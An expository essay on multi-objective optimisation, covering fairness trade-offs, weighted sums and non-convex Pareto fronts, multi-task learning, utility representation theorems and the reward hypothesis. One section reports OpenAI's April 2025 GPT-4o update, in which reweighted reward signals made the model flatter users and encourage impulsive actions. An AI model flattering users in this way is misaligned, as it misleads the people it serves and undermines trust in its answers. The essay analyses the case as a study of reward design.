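An importance score computed from a loss cannot reveal anything that the loss omits. Consider two hypothetical hospitals with the same features, costs and model. At the first, patients' need equals their cost, while at the second it is x1 + 4·x2. The permutation scores measured against cost are 18 and 2 at both hospitals, because need does not enter the calculation. More data and a better estimation method would not change this.

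Doshi-Velez and Kim nevertheless see explanations as one way to make such gaps visible. This can work when the reader knows something the loss does not include. The doctors who saw that a model treated asthma as protective knew asthma was dangerous. A reader who saw past spending at the top of the algorithm's ranking might likewise have asked whether cost was the right target. But past spending does predict future spending, so the score would have looked reasonable. Obermeyer and colleagues needed the health records to establish the bias. Lipton adds that explanations designed to satisfy users may be plausible but misleading.

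### Scores for a second objective

If an analyst can measure what the loss leaves out, a separate score can show how each feature affects it. Suppose x1 has the same average in two groups of patients, while x2 averages 1 lower in one group. The model's average prediction is then 1 lower for that group, and the whole gap comes from x2, even though x1 is much more important for predicting cost. *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) adapts Shapley values to divide a model's unfairness, instead of its accuracy, among the features. It warns against using the importance of a protected characteristic such as race to judge fairness, because such scores are easy to manipulate. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) combines a test of whether a model meets a given fairness criterion with scores that attribute any disparity to particular features.

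*Information Theoretic Measures for Fairness-aware Feature Selection* (2021) gives each feature one score for accuracy and another for discrimination, and then combines them:

> combined score = accuracy score − α × discrimination score

Suppose that feature A scores 0.5 for accuracy and 0.3 for discrimination, while feature B scores 0.4 and 0.1. A ranks higher if α, the weight on discrimination, is less than 0.5, and B ranks higher if α is greater. The data do not determine α, so someone has to decide how much discrimination matters relative to accuracy.

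An analyst can also compare several possible targets before training the final model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) reports that a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients was enough to identify the least biased of the three targets in the health cost problem. The comparison requires records of all three targets, so a hospital that had stored only costs could not have made it.

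### Choosing among models with nearly equal loss

Modellers can also use a second objective to choose between models that predict about equally well, such as those in a Rashomon set. In the example, the hospital could accept slightly worse predictions of cost to get better predictions of need. The table shows the lowest average squared error a linear model can achieve in predicting need, for a given error in predicting cost. The variance of cost is 10.

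| Error against cost | As a share of the variance of cost | Lowest error against need |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 13 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 10.8 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 8.4 |
| 1 | 10% | 6.8 |
| 13 | 130% | 0 |

Accepting a cost error of 1% of the variance reduces the error against need by 17%. The cost error barely rises at first because it starts at its minimum. If the coefficients move a small distance d from their best values for predicting cost towards those for predicting need, the cost error rises by d², while the error against need falls by about 7.2·d. When d is 0.1, the cost error rises by 0.01 and the error against need falls by about 0.7. Larger changes raise the cost error much more, and a model that predicted need perfectly would predict cost less accurately than one that gave every patient the average.

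In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) found that improving fairness reduced accuracy only negligibly in practice when public bodies had to allocate limited resources. The result held across the policy areas they studied, over time, and for different levels of resources and sizes of the protected groups. It also agreed with their earlier work on social services intended to keep people out of jail in Los Angeles.

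Simplifying a model can also improve its decisions. In Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' health example, leaving out 22 predictors improved the selection of patients with high needs. But the smaller model still had 128 predictors, and the researchers chose which ones to remove with need in mind. Lipton warns against giving up accuracy for transparency without a good reason, because a model that doctors find easier to trust may be worse for patients' health.

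Other evidence casts doubt on the idea that a second objective can usually be met with little loss on the first. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that privacy can conflict with both prediction quality and non-discrimination. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that definitions of fairness can also conflict with each other, so a model chosen to satisfy one may violate another. Rodolfa and colleagues found small trade-offs in one broad type of decision, which does not guarantee that they will be small in medicine or lending.

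In the hospital algorithm study, Obermeyer and colleagues describe the three models' performance as similar. The model trained on chronic conditions captured 18.2% of avoidable costs, almost as much as the 18.7% captured by the model trained on total costs. But it captured 12.1% of total costs, while the cost-trained model captured 16.5%. That drop of more than a quarter would matter to an insurer that mainly wanted to find expensive patients. The cost target was the source of the bias, so searching only among models that predict total costs almost perfectly would probably have removed only part of it.

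## What a weighted sum of objectives cannot reach

The linear models at the end of the previous section trade accuracy on cost against accuracy on need. Each has the lowest possible error against need for its level of error against cost, so the hospital cannot improve it on one measure without making it worse on the other. An option with this property is Pareto-optimal. The Pareto front is the set of all Pareto-optimal options, and it forms the edge of what is attainable on a plot of one loss against the other.

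An optimiser needs one number to minimise, so developers have to turn several objectives into one. This step is scalarisation, and the usual method is a weighted sum. For two losses it is

> (1 − w)·L₁ + w·L₂

with a weight w between 0 and 1. For the hospital's models, L₁ is the error against cost and L₂ is the error against need. At w = 0.28, the best model has errors of about 1 and 6.8, which was one of the rows in the table. Raising w from 0 to 1 produces every model on this front in turn. Some other fronts contain options that no weight can produce.

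### Three models and two groups of patients

Suppose the hospital instead has to choose one of three finished models. L₁ is now a model's average loss for patients under 65, and L₂ is its average loss for older patients. Model A has losses of 1 and 9, model B has losses of 9 and 1, and model C has losses of 6 and 6. All three are Pareto-optimal. Replacing C with A, for example, helps younger patients but harms older ones.

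| Weight on older patients, w | A (1, 9) | B (9, 1) | C (6, 6) | Lowest weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 | 6 | A |
| 0.25 | 3 | 7 | 6 | A |
| 0.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6 | A |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | A and B |
| 0.6 | 5.8 | 4.2 | 6 | B |
| 0.75 | 7 | 3 | 6 | B |
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 6 | B |

No weight makes C the minimum. The weighted sum for A is 1 + 8w, which is below 6 when w is less than 5/8. For B it is 9 − 8w, which is below 6 when w is more than 3/8. Every w meets at least one of these conditions.

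The choice jumps from A to B when w passes one half. If a hospital raised w from 0.49 to 0.51, hoping for slightly better predictions for older patients, their loss would fall from 9 to 1, but the loss for younger patients would rise from 1 to 9.

### The shape of the front

On a plot with L₁ on the horizontal axis and L₂ on the vertical axis, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. Minimising the weighted sum means sliding this line towards the origin until it reaches the last option. C and the origin are on opposite sides of the line through A and B, so the sliding line always reaches C before at least one of A and B, and C is never selected. If C had losses of 4 and 4, it would be on the same side as the origin, and any w between 3/8 and 5/8 would select it.

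A front with a dent like the one at C is non-convex. Chiu (2025) explains in *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* that a straight line cannot be tangent to the front inside a dent without cutting through it elsewhere. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) had already stated, for neural networks, that no set of weights can handle such a front.

The hospital's linear models avoided the problem because squared error in a linear model is a convex function of the coefficients, meaning that its graph curves upwards like a bowl. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) notes that a weighted sum can reach the whole front if every loss is convex. This guarantee does not extend to neural networks. *PINNverse* (2025), which trains networks to fit noisy measurements while obeying a differential equation, reports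 that the fronts for these networks typically have both convex and non-convex parts.

The same thing happens on a smooth front. Suppose the best attainable losses lie on a quarter of a circle around the origin, running from (0, 1) to (1, 0). At the midpoint both losses are about 0.71 and their sum is 1.41, while at either end the sum is 1. With equal weights, the midpoint is therefore the worst point on the front, and training that started close to it would drift to one of the ends.

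Yet the midpoint is Pareto stationary, which is a common local standard for neural networks. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) defines a model as Pareto stationary if some weighted average of the gradients of its losses is zero. To a first approximation, no small change to such a model lowers all its losses together. An optimiser that searches only for changes that lower every loss could therefore stop at the midpoint, whereas one that minimises the weighted sum would not stay there.

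### Other ways to get a single number

The hospital can select C by minimising the larger of the two losses, which is 9 for A, 9 for B and 6 for C. This is the simplest case of the Chebyshev method, which minimises

> max over j of wⱼ·(Lⱼ − zⱼ)

Here zⱼ is a reference value for loss j, usually the lowest value that loss can reach. *Scalarization via utility functions in multi-objective optimization* (Lampariello, Sagratella and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as minimising the distance from the ideal point formed by these values, measured as the largest shortfall on any objective. In the example the ideal point is (1, 1). If the weights are again 1 − w and w, the method selects A when w is below about 0.38, B when w is above about 0.62, and C in between.

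Points with the same Chebyshev value lie on an L-shaped line instead of a straight one, and the corner of the L can reach into a dent. Chiu cites a theorem that the method can find every Pareto-optimal option, whatever the shape of the front, but notes that the minimisation is harder. The method also ignores every loss except the worst. A fourth model with losses of 6 and 2 would tie with C, even though it would be better for older patients and no worse for younger ones. The hospital would need a second rule to break the tie, such as choosing the model with the lower sum.

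Another method is to cap one loss and minimise the other. If the hospital rejects any model with a loss above 7 for younger patients, only A and C remain, and C has the lower loss for older patients. Any cap from 6 up to just under 9 selects C, while a lower cap selects A and a cap of 9 or more selects B. The same method produced the previous section's table of hospital models. Helfrich, Herzel and colleagues (2023), in *Using Scalarizations for the Approximation of Multiobjective Optimization Problems*, note that methods of this type can find all the Pareto-optimal options.

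| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest sum of the losses | 10 | 10 | 12 | A or B |
| Lowest value of the larger loss | 9 | 9 | 6 | C |
| Lowest L₂, with L₁ capped at 7 | 9 | Excluded | 6 | C |
| Lowest sum of the squared losses | 82 | 82 | 72 | C |

The last row is also a weighted sum, but of squared losses. Squaring moves C from the far side of the line between A and B to the near side. Whether a front has a dent therefore depends partly on the scale of the losses. A team that reports average squared errors may have a convex front where a team that reports the square roots of those averages does not.

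Multiplication also curves the lines of equal score. Lampariello and colleagues subtract each loss from a fixed reference level and combine the resulting gains with functions from economics, one of which multiplies them. With a reference level of 10, the gains are 9 and 1 for A, 1 and 9 for B, and 4 and 4 for C. The products are 9, 9 and 16, so C wins. Their proof that such functions can reach every Pareto-optimal option assumes convex losses, in which case a weighted sum could also reach them all. The product can fail when the dent is deeper. If C had losses of 8 and 8, its product would be 4, and raising the gains to different powers would never put it ahead of both A and B. Chiu, who uses a product to find groups of patients that are both large and responsive to treatment, accepts this limit because the product is easier to optimise than the Chebyshev value.

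C is thus out of reach for a weighted sum of these losses, but not for every single number. (Whether any single number represents what a person or an organisation prefers is a separate question.)

Missing C may also matter less than it seems. Helfrich and colleagues review proofs that, when losses are positive, a weighted sum can find an option whose losses are each within a fixed factor of any given option's. With two losses the factor is 2. We can see why by dividing each loss by its value for C and adding the results. C scores 1 + 1 = 2, so the option with the lowest score has at most 2, and neither of its losses can be more than twice C's. In the example, the largest loss of A or B is only 1.5 times C's.

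This guarantee fails for quantities to be maximised, such as rewards. Suppose three models have rewards of (100, 1), (1, 100) and (50, 50). A weighted sum is always highest for one of the first two, so choosing by it leaves one objective with a reward of 1 when 50 was available. In other examples, the shortfall can be arbitrarily large. Helfrich and colleagues prove that other scalarisations can provide a guarantee for rewards as good as the one weighted sums provide for losses.

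### Choosing by coin toss

A defender of weighted sums can question whether C was worth finding. If the hospital tosses a fair coin to choose between A and B, each group's expected loss is 5, lower than the 6 under C. Once random choices are allowed, C is no longer Pareto-optimal, so failing to find it is not a flaw in the weighted sum.

Hu and colleagues turn this idea into a general remedy, a randomised network that runs one network with probability t and another with probability 1 − t. Its expected loss on each task is the average of the two networks' losses, weighted by these probabilities. On the plot, mixtures of A and B fill in the straight line between them. Mixtures of all the available networks remove every dent, so each point on the new front minimises some weighted sum.

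At w = 0.5, model A, model B and every mixture of the two have a weighted sum of 5, so the hospital needs some other reason to choose between A and B with a fair coin.

The average also doesn't show what happens to individual patients. If the hospital tosses the coin once and uses the selected model for everyone, one group gets a loss of 1 and the other gets 9. If it tosses the coin for every patient, each group averages 5, but each patient still gets a model whose average loss for their group is 1 or 9. Two patients with identical records could then receive different predictions.

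The coin toss therefore beats C only if we judge them by expected loss. If harm grows with the square of the loss, the toss has an expected harm of (1 + 81)/2 = 41 for each group, while C has a harm of 36. Randomising is easier to defend when a system makes many small decisions about the same person, such as which news story to show first, than when it may make only one, such as a patient's diagnosis, because good and bad outcomes can average out over many decisions.

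### Weights, units and uneven steps

A weight of one half does not mean that two objectives count equally, because the result also depends on their units. If the hospital recorded the loss for younger patients in units ten times smaller, A would have losses of 10 and 9, and B would have losses of 90 and 1. The choice would then switch from A to B at w = 0.91 instead of 0.5, although the models would be the same. Developers often rescale the losses to make them comparable. However, *Solving Highly Constrained Multi-Objective Decision Problems with Preference-Guided Metaheuristics* (Timp, Yorke-Smith and Wolfert, 2026) points out that the choice of scale is often arbitrary too.

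The Chebyshev method has the same weakness. In the new units the larger loss is 10 for A, 90 for B and 60 for C, so equal weights now select A. A cap is easier to keep consistent, since the hospital only has to convert the limit from 7 to 70.

Even with fixed units, equal steps in the weight rarely produce equal steps in the outcome. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, compare the weight to a dial that moves the outcome along the front at an uneven speed. They study systems that choose among options at random, as language models do when they generate text. Training often penalises such a system for departing too far from a reference version of itself. In the simplest case, with a single choice to make, the best probability for option a is proportional to

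> π₀(a) · exp(−S(a)/β)

where π₀(a) is its probability in the reference version, S(a) is its weighted sum of losses, and β is the strength of the penalty. If the reference version gives A, B and C equal probabilities and β is 1, the formula gives these results:

| w | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Expected L₁ | Expected L₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | under 1% | 1% | 1.04 | 8.98 |
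| 0.25 | 94% | 2% | 5% | 1.37 | 8.72 |
| 0.5 | 42% | 42% | 16% | 5.16 | 5.16 |
| 0.75 | 2% | 94% | 5% | 8.72 | 1.37 |
| 1 | under 1% | 99% | 1% | 8.98 | 1.04 |

The penalty replaces the sudden jump with a gradual change and breaks the tie at one half. But moving the weight through the first quarter of its range raises the expected loss for younger patients by only 0.33, while moving it through the second quarter raises it by 3.79. A developer who tried only these five weights would miss most of the trade-offs between the extremes and the exact middle.

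Jiang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, weighted sums reach the whole front for systems of this type. The proof assumes the system can produce any set of probabilities, which a real network with limited capacity may be unable to do. Their method, SURF, trains models at evenly spaced weights, measures the distances between neighbouring outcomes, and shifts the weights to even out the gaps.

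SURF was tested on a small language model that summarises Reddit posts, with one reward for quality and another for factual accuracy. With evenly spaced weights, the longest gap between neighbouring outcomes was about 5.9 times the shortest. SURF reduced this ratio to 2.9 on average, but the standard deviation was 5.4 across batches of only 64 prompts, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Whether the gaps count as even also depends on the units of the two rewards.

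### The dispute in multi-task learning

Multi-task learning trains one network for several tasks, such as labelling the objects in a street scene and estimating their distance. Each task has its own loss, and the simplest approach is to minimise the plain sum of the losses. Many researchers have proposed optimisers that calculate a gradient for each task and then combine the gradients. PCGrad removes the part of each gradient that conflicts with another task's gradient. MGDA looks for a change that lowers every loss and stops when it finds none.

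Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, tested whether specialised optimisers are worth the extra work. They used pictures of overlapping digits, photographs of faces with 40 attributes to identify, street scenes, and simulated robot tasks. No specialised optimiser consistently beat the plain sum when training with the sum included standard precautions against problems such as overfitting. The plain sum also needed much less computing time. With 50 robot tasks, a run took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad or MGDA.

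Kurin and colleagues suggest that specialised optimisers looked better in earlier studies partly because they reduce overfitting. MGDA, for instance, can stop at any Pareto-stationary point, even if the plain sum could still fall. They do not rule out problems on which the plain sum does worse.

Hu and colleagues asked whether a weighted sum can find every Pareto-optimal solution if a developer tries all possible weights. They studied linear networks in which a shared layer reduces the inputs to q numbers, and each of k tasks makes its prediction from those numbers. If q is at least k, all the tasks can reach their lowest losses at once, so the Pareto front is a single point and the weights don't matter. If q is smaller, lowering one task's loss can raise another's.

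They proved exact conditions for two cases, q = 1 and q = k − 1, under some technical assumptions about the front. When q = 1, a weighted sum reaches the whole front only if the developer can reverse the signs of some tasks' targets so that no two tasks' best predictions are negatively correlated. Two tasks always meet this condition, since reversing one turns a negative correlation positive. Three tasks don't meet it if one pair is negatively correlated and the other two pairs are positively correlated, because reversing any task flips the signs of two correlations, which always leaves at least one negative. In a simple model with randomly drawn tasks, the probability of meeting the condition falls rapidly as the number of tasks grows.

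To check the result on real data, Hu and colleagues predicted three torques in a robot arm with q = 1. They trained 100,000 models with randomly chosen task weights. The results clustered where the network did well on one or two tasks and left much of the middle of the front empty. MGDA and a variant of it each found a balanced solution there. The proofs cover only linear networks whose tasks all share the same inputs, and Hu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the proofs extend to nonlinear networks.

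The two sets of findings are compatible. On the face data, Kurin and colleagues found that training on the plain sum without precautions against overfitting quickly drove every task's training loss towards its minimum. This resembles Hu and colleagues' case of a network large enough for all its tasks, where any choice of weights works.

Gama and Grassi (2025), in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, studied problems where tasks interfere more. They measured how much better or worse a shared network did, on average, than separate networks for each task. They also tried fixed but unequal weights taken from a run of a specialised optimiser.

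| Problem | Equal weights | Fixed unequal weights | Best specialised optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping digits (classify one, redraw the other) | −9.0% | −3.3% | −2.1% |
| Street scenes (three tasks) | −5.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Molecules (11 properties) | −135.7% | −53.7% | −53.6% |

Equal weights did much worse on the molecules, so Kurin and colleagues' result does not extend to every problem. But well-chosen fixed weights almost matched the best specialised optimiser, which suggests that the equally weighted sum failed here mainly because its weights were wrong. Good weights were hard to find. Weights from a run with a different learning rate gave results ranging from about −50% to −95% on the molecules. *AutoScale* (2025) also concludes from several large experiments that weighted sums often match or beat other optimisers, and describes finding the weights efficiently as a major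 open challenge.

These experiments are weaker evidence against Hu and colleagues than they appear, because most of the scores are averages over tasks, and an average is itself a weighted sum. The average is 5 for A and B and 6 for C, so an optimiser that found C would fail on such a benchmark. To find out whether weighted sums miss balanced solutions in large nonlinear networks, researchers would have to train with many different weightings of the tasks and compare the losses task by task.

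### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the company's own account of what happened.

According to OpenAI, training uses many reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them, and the relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

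A small change in weights can change which answer scores higher, even if every signal is useful. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. With weights of 0.7 on the primary signal and 0.3 on approval, the honest answer scores higher overall, 6.8 to 6.2. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer scores higher, 6.6 to 6.4.

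OpenAI's account does not show that the model's front had a dent, or that a weighted sum could not have reached a better balance. The company did not publish the weights it used, and different ones might have prevented the problem. Its tests did not reveal the imbalance before release. Standard evaluations looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery.

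OpenAI said it would in future treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as grounds for blocking a release even when user trials went well. This works as a cap rather than a weight, because high user approval cannot make up for bad behaviour.

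## When a single number can represent a preference

In the previous section, no weighted sum of the two losses selected model C, but a hospital could select it by minimising the larger loss. One number can therefore represent a preference for C, and the weighted sum is just the wrong number. People who object to single objectives often run three claims together:

- No single number represents the preference.
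- A number exists, but nobody can state it.
- Somebody knows the number, but the training method cannot optimise it.

Each problem has a different remedy. If no single number can represent a hospital's preferences, the hospital needs another way to describe what it wants. If such a number exists but nobody can state it, the hospital needs better evidence about its own preferences. If the training method is at fault, the hospital can change the method. All three problems can arise even for a single decision maker, with no disagreements between people to reconcile.

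### Debreu's theorem

The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that one number can represent any preference that meets three conditions. The theorem covers options described by any list of measurable quantities, such as models compared on several losses.

- The preference is complete if, for any two options, the decision maker either prefers one or finds them equally good.
- It is transitive if, whenever x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, x is at least as good as z.
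- It is continuous if very small changes never reverse a strict preference. When x is better than y, every option close enough to x is better than every option close enough to y.

There is then a function u, called a utility function, such that

> u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x is at least as good as y

If lower losses are always better, we can construct the number by finding an equally good model that has the same loss for both groups. Suppose the hospital finds model A, with losses of 1 and 9, exactly as good as a model with losses of 7 and 7. Then A scores 7, while C, with losses of 6 and 6, scores 6, so the hospital prefers C. Completeness means that the hospital can compare A with every model that has two equal losses. Continuity ensures that one of those models is exactly as good as A, and transitivity ensures that ranking models from lowest to highest score matches the hospital's preferences.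 Since the score is a loss, u is minus the score. The same method works for a hundred losses.

The theorem is the main objection to the claim that a single number cannot represent many objectives, because its conditions do not limit the number of objectives. Someone who believes that no number can capture safety, fairness and cost together has to show which condition fails. The number need not be a weighted sum, and it represents only an order. Scores of 49 and 36 would give the same order as 7 and 6, so the scores do not show how much worse A is, or whether harm to the two groups is the same kind of thing.

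When results are uncertain, a preference must meet more conditions for a single number to represent it, because training usually maximises an expected value. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out the classic result of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The expected value of some utility function represents a preference if and only if the preference is complete, transitive, continuous and independent. Independence means that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, does not change which is preferred.

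A hospital that judges every choice by the larger of two groups' expected losses violates independence. If model A gives the groups expected losses of 1 and 9, and model B gives them 9 and 1, the hospital is indifferent between the models. But it prefers a fair coin toss between them, which gives each group an expected loss of 5. The larger expected loss is a single number that represents this preference, but no expected utility can represent it. A and B would need equal utilities, and the expected utility of the toss is their average, so the toss would rank no higher than either model.

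### Safety first, with cost as a tie-break

A lexicographic preference orders options the way a dictionary orders words. Suppose a hospital always chooses the treatment with the lower risk of death and compares costs only when the risks are exactly equal. This preference is complete and transitive, but not continuous. The hospital prefers a €2,000 treatment to a €1,000 one if the risk is lower by any amount, but switches to the cheaper treatment once the risks are equal.

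No function u can represent this preference if risk can take any value in a range. If such a function existed, then at each level of risk the €1,000 treatment would have a higher u than the €2,000 treatment, leaving a gap between the two numbers. The gaps for different risks would never overlap, because even the €2,000 treatment at a lower risk is preferred to the €1,000 treatment at a higher risk. Every gap contains a fraction, so we could pick a different fraction for each level of risk. But Georg Cantor proved that a range of real numbers contains more numbers than there are fractions, so this is impossible.

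The proof applies only when risk can take any value in a continuous range. If the hospital records risk in whole deaths per thousand, and cost is always below €10,000, then 10,000 × risk + cost ranks the treatments correctly, with the lowest total best. Recording risk to six more decimal places would require a weight of 10 billion, and a computer could then lose the cost to rounding. The problem also returns if the hospital can choose between treatments at random with any probability, because it can then produce any expected risk between those of the treatments.

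Few people would consistently follow a strictly lexicographic preference. A hospital that did would spend its whole budget to reduce one patient's risk by a trillionth, and cost would hardly ever matter, since exact ties in risk are rare. "Safety first" more often means keeping risk below a limit and then minimising cost. That preference is also discontinuous, but a single number can represent it. We can score every treatment within the limit as 1/(1 + cost) and every other treatment as minus its risk. Continuity is therefore not necessary for such a number to exist, although it is sufficient.

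Developers can also optimise a lexicographic goal without reducing it to a single number. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops axioms for such goals, and the algorithm in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) works through the objectives in order. It finds the best value for the most important objective, keeps every action within a small tolerance of that value, and then optimises the next objective among those actions. Suppose risk matters more than cost, and three treatments have risks of 1.00, 1.05 and 1.30 and cost €9,000, €4,000 and €1,000 respectively. With a tolerance of 0.1, the algorithm keeps the first two treatments and selects the cheaper one, at €4,000.

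### Options that are neither better, worse nor equal

Completeness can fail too. Suppose someone choosing between careers in law and music prefers neither. An extra €500 a year in law may not change that, even though it would make law the better choice if the two careers had been equally good. The philosopher Ruth Chang uses this small-improvement argument to conclude that one option can be neither better than another, nor worse, nor equally good.

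Assigning each option a single number cannot represent the preferences of someone who prefers neither law nor music, and still does not prefer law when it comes with a raise. If law and music had the same utility, law with the raise would have a higher utility than music, so the person would prefer it. If their utilities differed, the person would have preferred one before the raise. Chang calls such options "on a par", while other philosophers call them incomparable. Bowling and colleagues likewise distinguish being equally satisfied with an apple or a banana from having no preference at all.

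A set of utility functions can represent an incomplete preference. Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without completeness in 1962, and *Coordinate-free utility theory* (2025) lists much of the work that followed. In the usual form, with U for the set of functions,

> x is at least as good as y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U

Suppose the person would accept any weight on pay from 30% to 70%, with the rest on how interesting the work is:

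| Career | Pay | Interest | Score with 30% on pay | Score with 70% on pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 8 | 4 | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| Law with a small raise | 8.1 | 4 | 5.23 | 6.87 |
| Music | 4 | 8 | 6.8 | 5.2 |

The raise improves law under every weighting in U, but law doesn't beat music under all of them, with or without it. To do that, law would have to score more than about 13.3 for pay. If U contained every possible weighting, one option would count as at least as good as another overall only if it were at least as good on every objective. The Pareto front is based on this comparison.

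For uncertain options, this kind of representation also requires preferences to satisfy versions of independence and continuity. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) uses a representation theorem of this kind to extend decision theory to quantum settings.

### The reply that everyone has to choose

The person will choose one career or the other, but the choice does not show that a fixed ranking produced it. The same person might choose music over law with the raise today, and law without the raise over music next year. No fixed utility function fits both choices, because music would need a utility at least as high as law with the raise and no higher than law without it. The person's tastes may have changed, but the range of weights in the table explains both choices even if they haven't.

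A stronger version of the reply is that such a person could lose money. Someone who holds the better-paid law job might swap it for music, then swap music for the law job without the raise. Neither swap goes against a preference, yet the person ends up with a worse job than the first one. People can avoid this by maximising a single fixed utility, or by remembering past options and never accepting one that is worse than something they have already given up. The second rule does not require a complete ranking, but it makes each choice depend on earlier ones.

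The defender can also recommend choosing by one function from the set. With equal weights, law and music both score 6, and law with the raise scores 6.05. Choosing by these scores never goes against a preference the person has, so a single number is enough for making decisions. But the scores also rank the better-paid law job above music, a preference the person does not have. An adviser who used them would confidently recommend that job and have no reason to ask the person.

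Perhaps the person has a complete ranking but does not know it. The small-improvement argument then fails, because the raise may make one career rank higher without the person realising. This is plausible for careers, whose consequences are hard to foresee, but less so for tastes. Someone who has just tried a tea and a coffee can still be unable to rank them, and it is unclear what further fact would determine the ranking.

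### A number that nobody can state

A set of utility functions can also describe an analyst's ignorance. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026), people's answers about their preferences narrow the weights on a task's objectives to a region consistent with those answers, rather than to a single set. In our career example, answers might narrow the weight on pay to between 30% and 70%. More questions could narrow the range further if the person's preference is complete, but if it is incomplete, the person will at some point have no more answers. An analyst who forces a choice at every question cannot tell whether the preference is complete.

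According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), a single number, the sum of separate utilities, represents preferences over a finite set of options when those preferences meet certain conditions. But a learning algorithm may be unable to recover the full sum, depending on which comparisons the data contain. The paper instead recommends a lexicographic utility for designing an AI system that lets people shut it down.

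Even someone who knows which outcomes are better may struggle to put numbers on them. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, cite earlier researchers on how hard it is for the designer of a household robot to assign a numerical value to a scuffed wall or a dropped fork. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, observe that describing a squirrel as maximising "survival" does not help in writing down a reward that would make a machine behave like a squirrel.

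Designers often choose the weights by trial and error. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of Hopper, a standard test in which a program learns to make a simulated robot hop. Its single score is a weighted sum of three objectives: 1.5 times the forward speed, 0.001 times a term for control effort, and a bonus for not falling.

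### "Reward is enough"

Hopper is a reinforcement learning task. Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that acts step by step, by giving it a number called the reward after each step. The agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises its expected total reward. Most methods multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, once for each step of delay. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that maximising such a total can capture everything we mean by goals and purposes.

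In "Reward is enough" (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further, proposing that reward maximisation can account for intelligence and all its abilities. They argued that a scalar reward (a single number at each step) can represent weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk, and they regarded methods for multiple objectives as solutions to special cases. Vamplew and colleagues replied that scalar reward is the special case, since a method that handles any number of rewards also handles one.

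Their other arguments support different claims. They are right that some lexicographic goals cannot be represented by a single number, but few goals are strictly lexicographic. They also object that weighted sums miss parts of some Pareto fronts, but this is a limit of weighted sums, not of single numbers in general. Finally, they argue from biology that animals pursue food, water and company, and that their priorities change with hunger and thirst. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) answers that having many drives does not by itself refute the reward hypothesis. If the agent's state (the information describing its current situation) includes hunger, one fixed reward function can give food a high reward when the animal is hungry and a low one when it is full.

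A more persuasive argument for separate rewards is that they let an agent adapt when priorities change. An agent that has learned how each action affects speed and energy use can switch to saving energy without starting again, while one that saw only the total cannot separate the two effects. In the tests that included Hopper, an agent trained on the single score learned one behaviour for all environments and failed in the harshest one. This is a good reason to keep the objectives separate during training, even when a single number could represent the preference at any one time.

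### Goals that a step-by-step reward cannot represent

Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step. Abel and colleagues prove that some simple tasks have no such reward. For example, suppose an agent alternates between two rooms whatever it does, and should always press button 1 in one room and button 2 in the other, in either arrangement. There are four policies:

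| Policy | Button in room 1 | Button in room 2 | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Q | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| R | 1 | 1 | No |
| S | 2 | 2 | No |

Each pair of policies uses every combination of room and button once, so P and Q together earn the same total reward as R and S together. P and Q therefore cannot both score higher than R and S. But a single number for each policy can represent the preference, with 1 for an acceptable policy and 0 for the others. If the state also recorded the last button pressed, a reward for changing buttons would represent it too.

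Abel and colleagues also provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward for a given task and environment, or reports that none exists. They ran it on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no suitable reward, so the problem also occurs outside contrived examples.

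Bowling and colleagues identify exactly which preferences a Markov reward can represent. They start from preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. If a preference meets the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, some utility function represents it, and the reward for a step can simply be the change in utility. But that change may depend on everything that happened before. For a Markov reward, the utility of a history that begins with step t and continues with h must have the form

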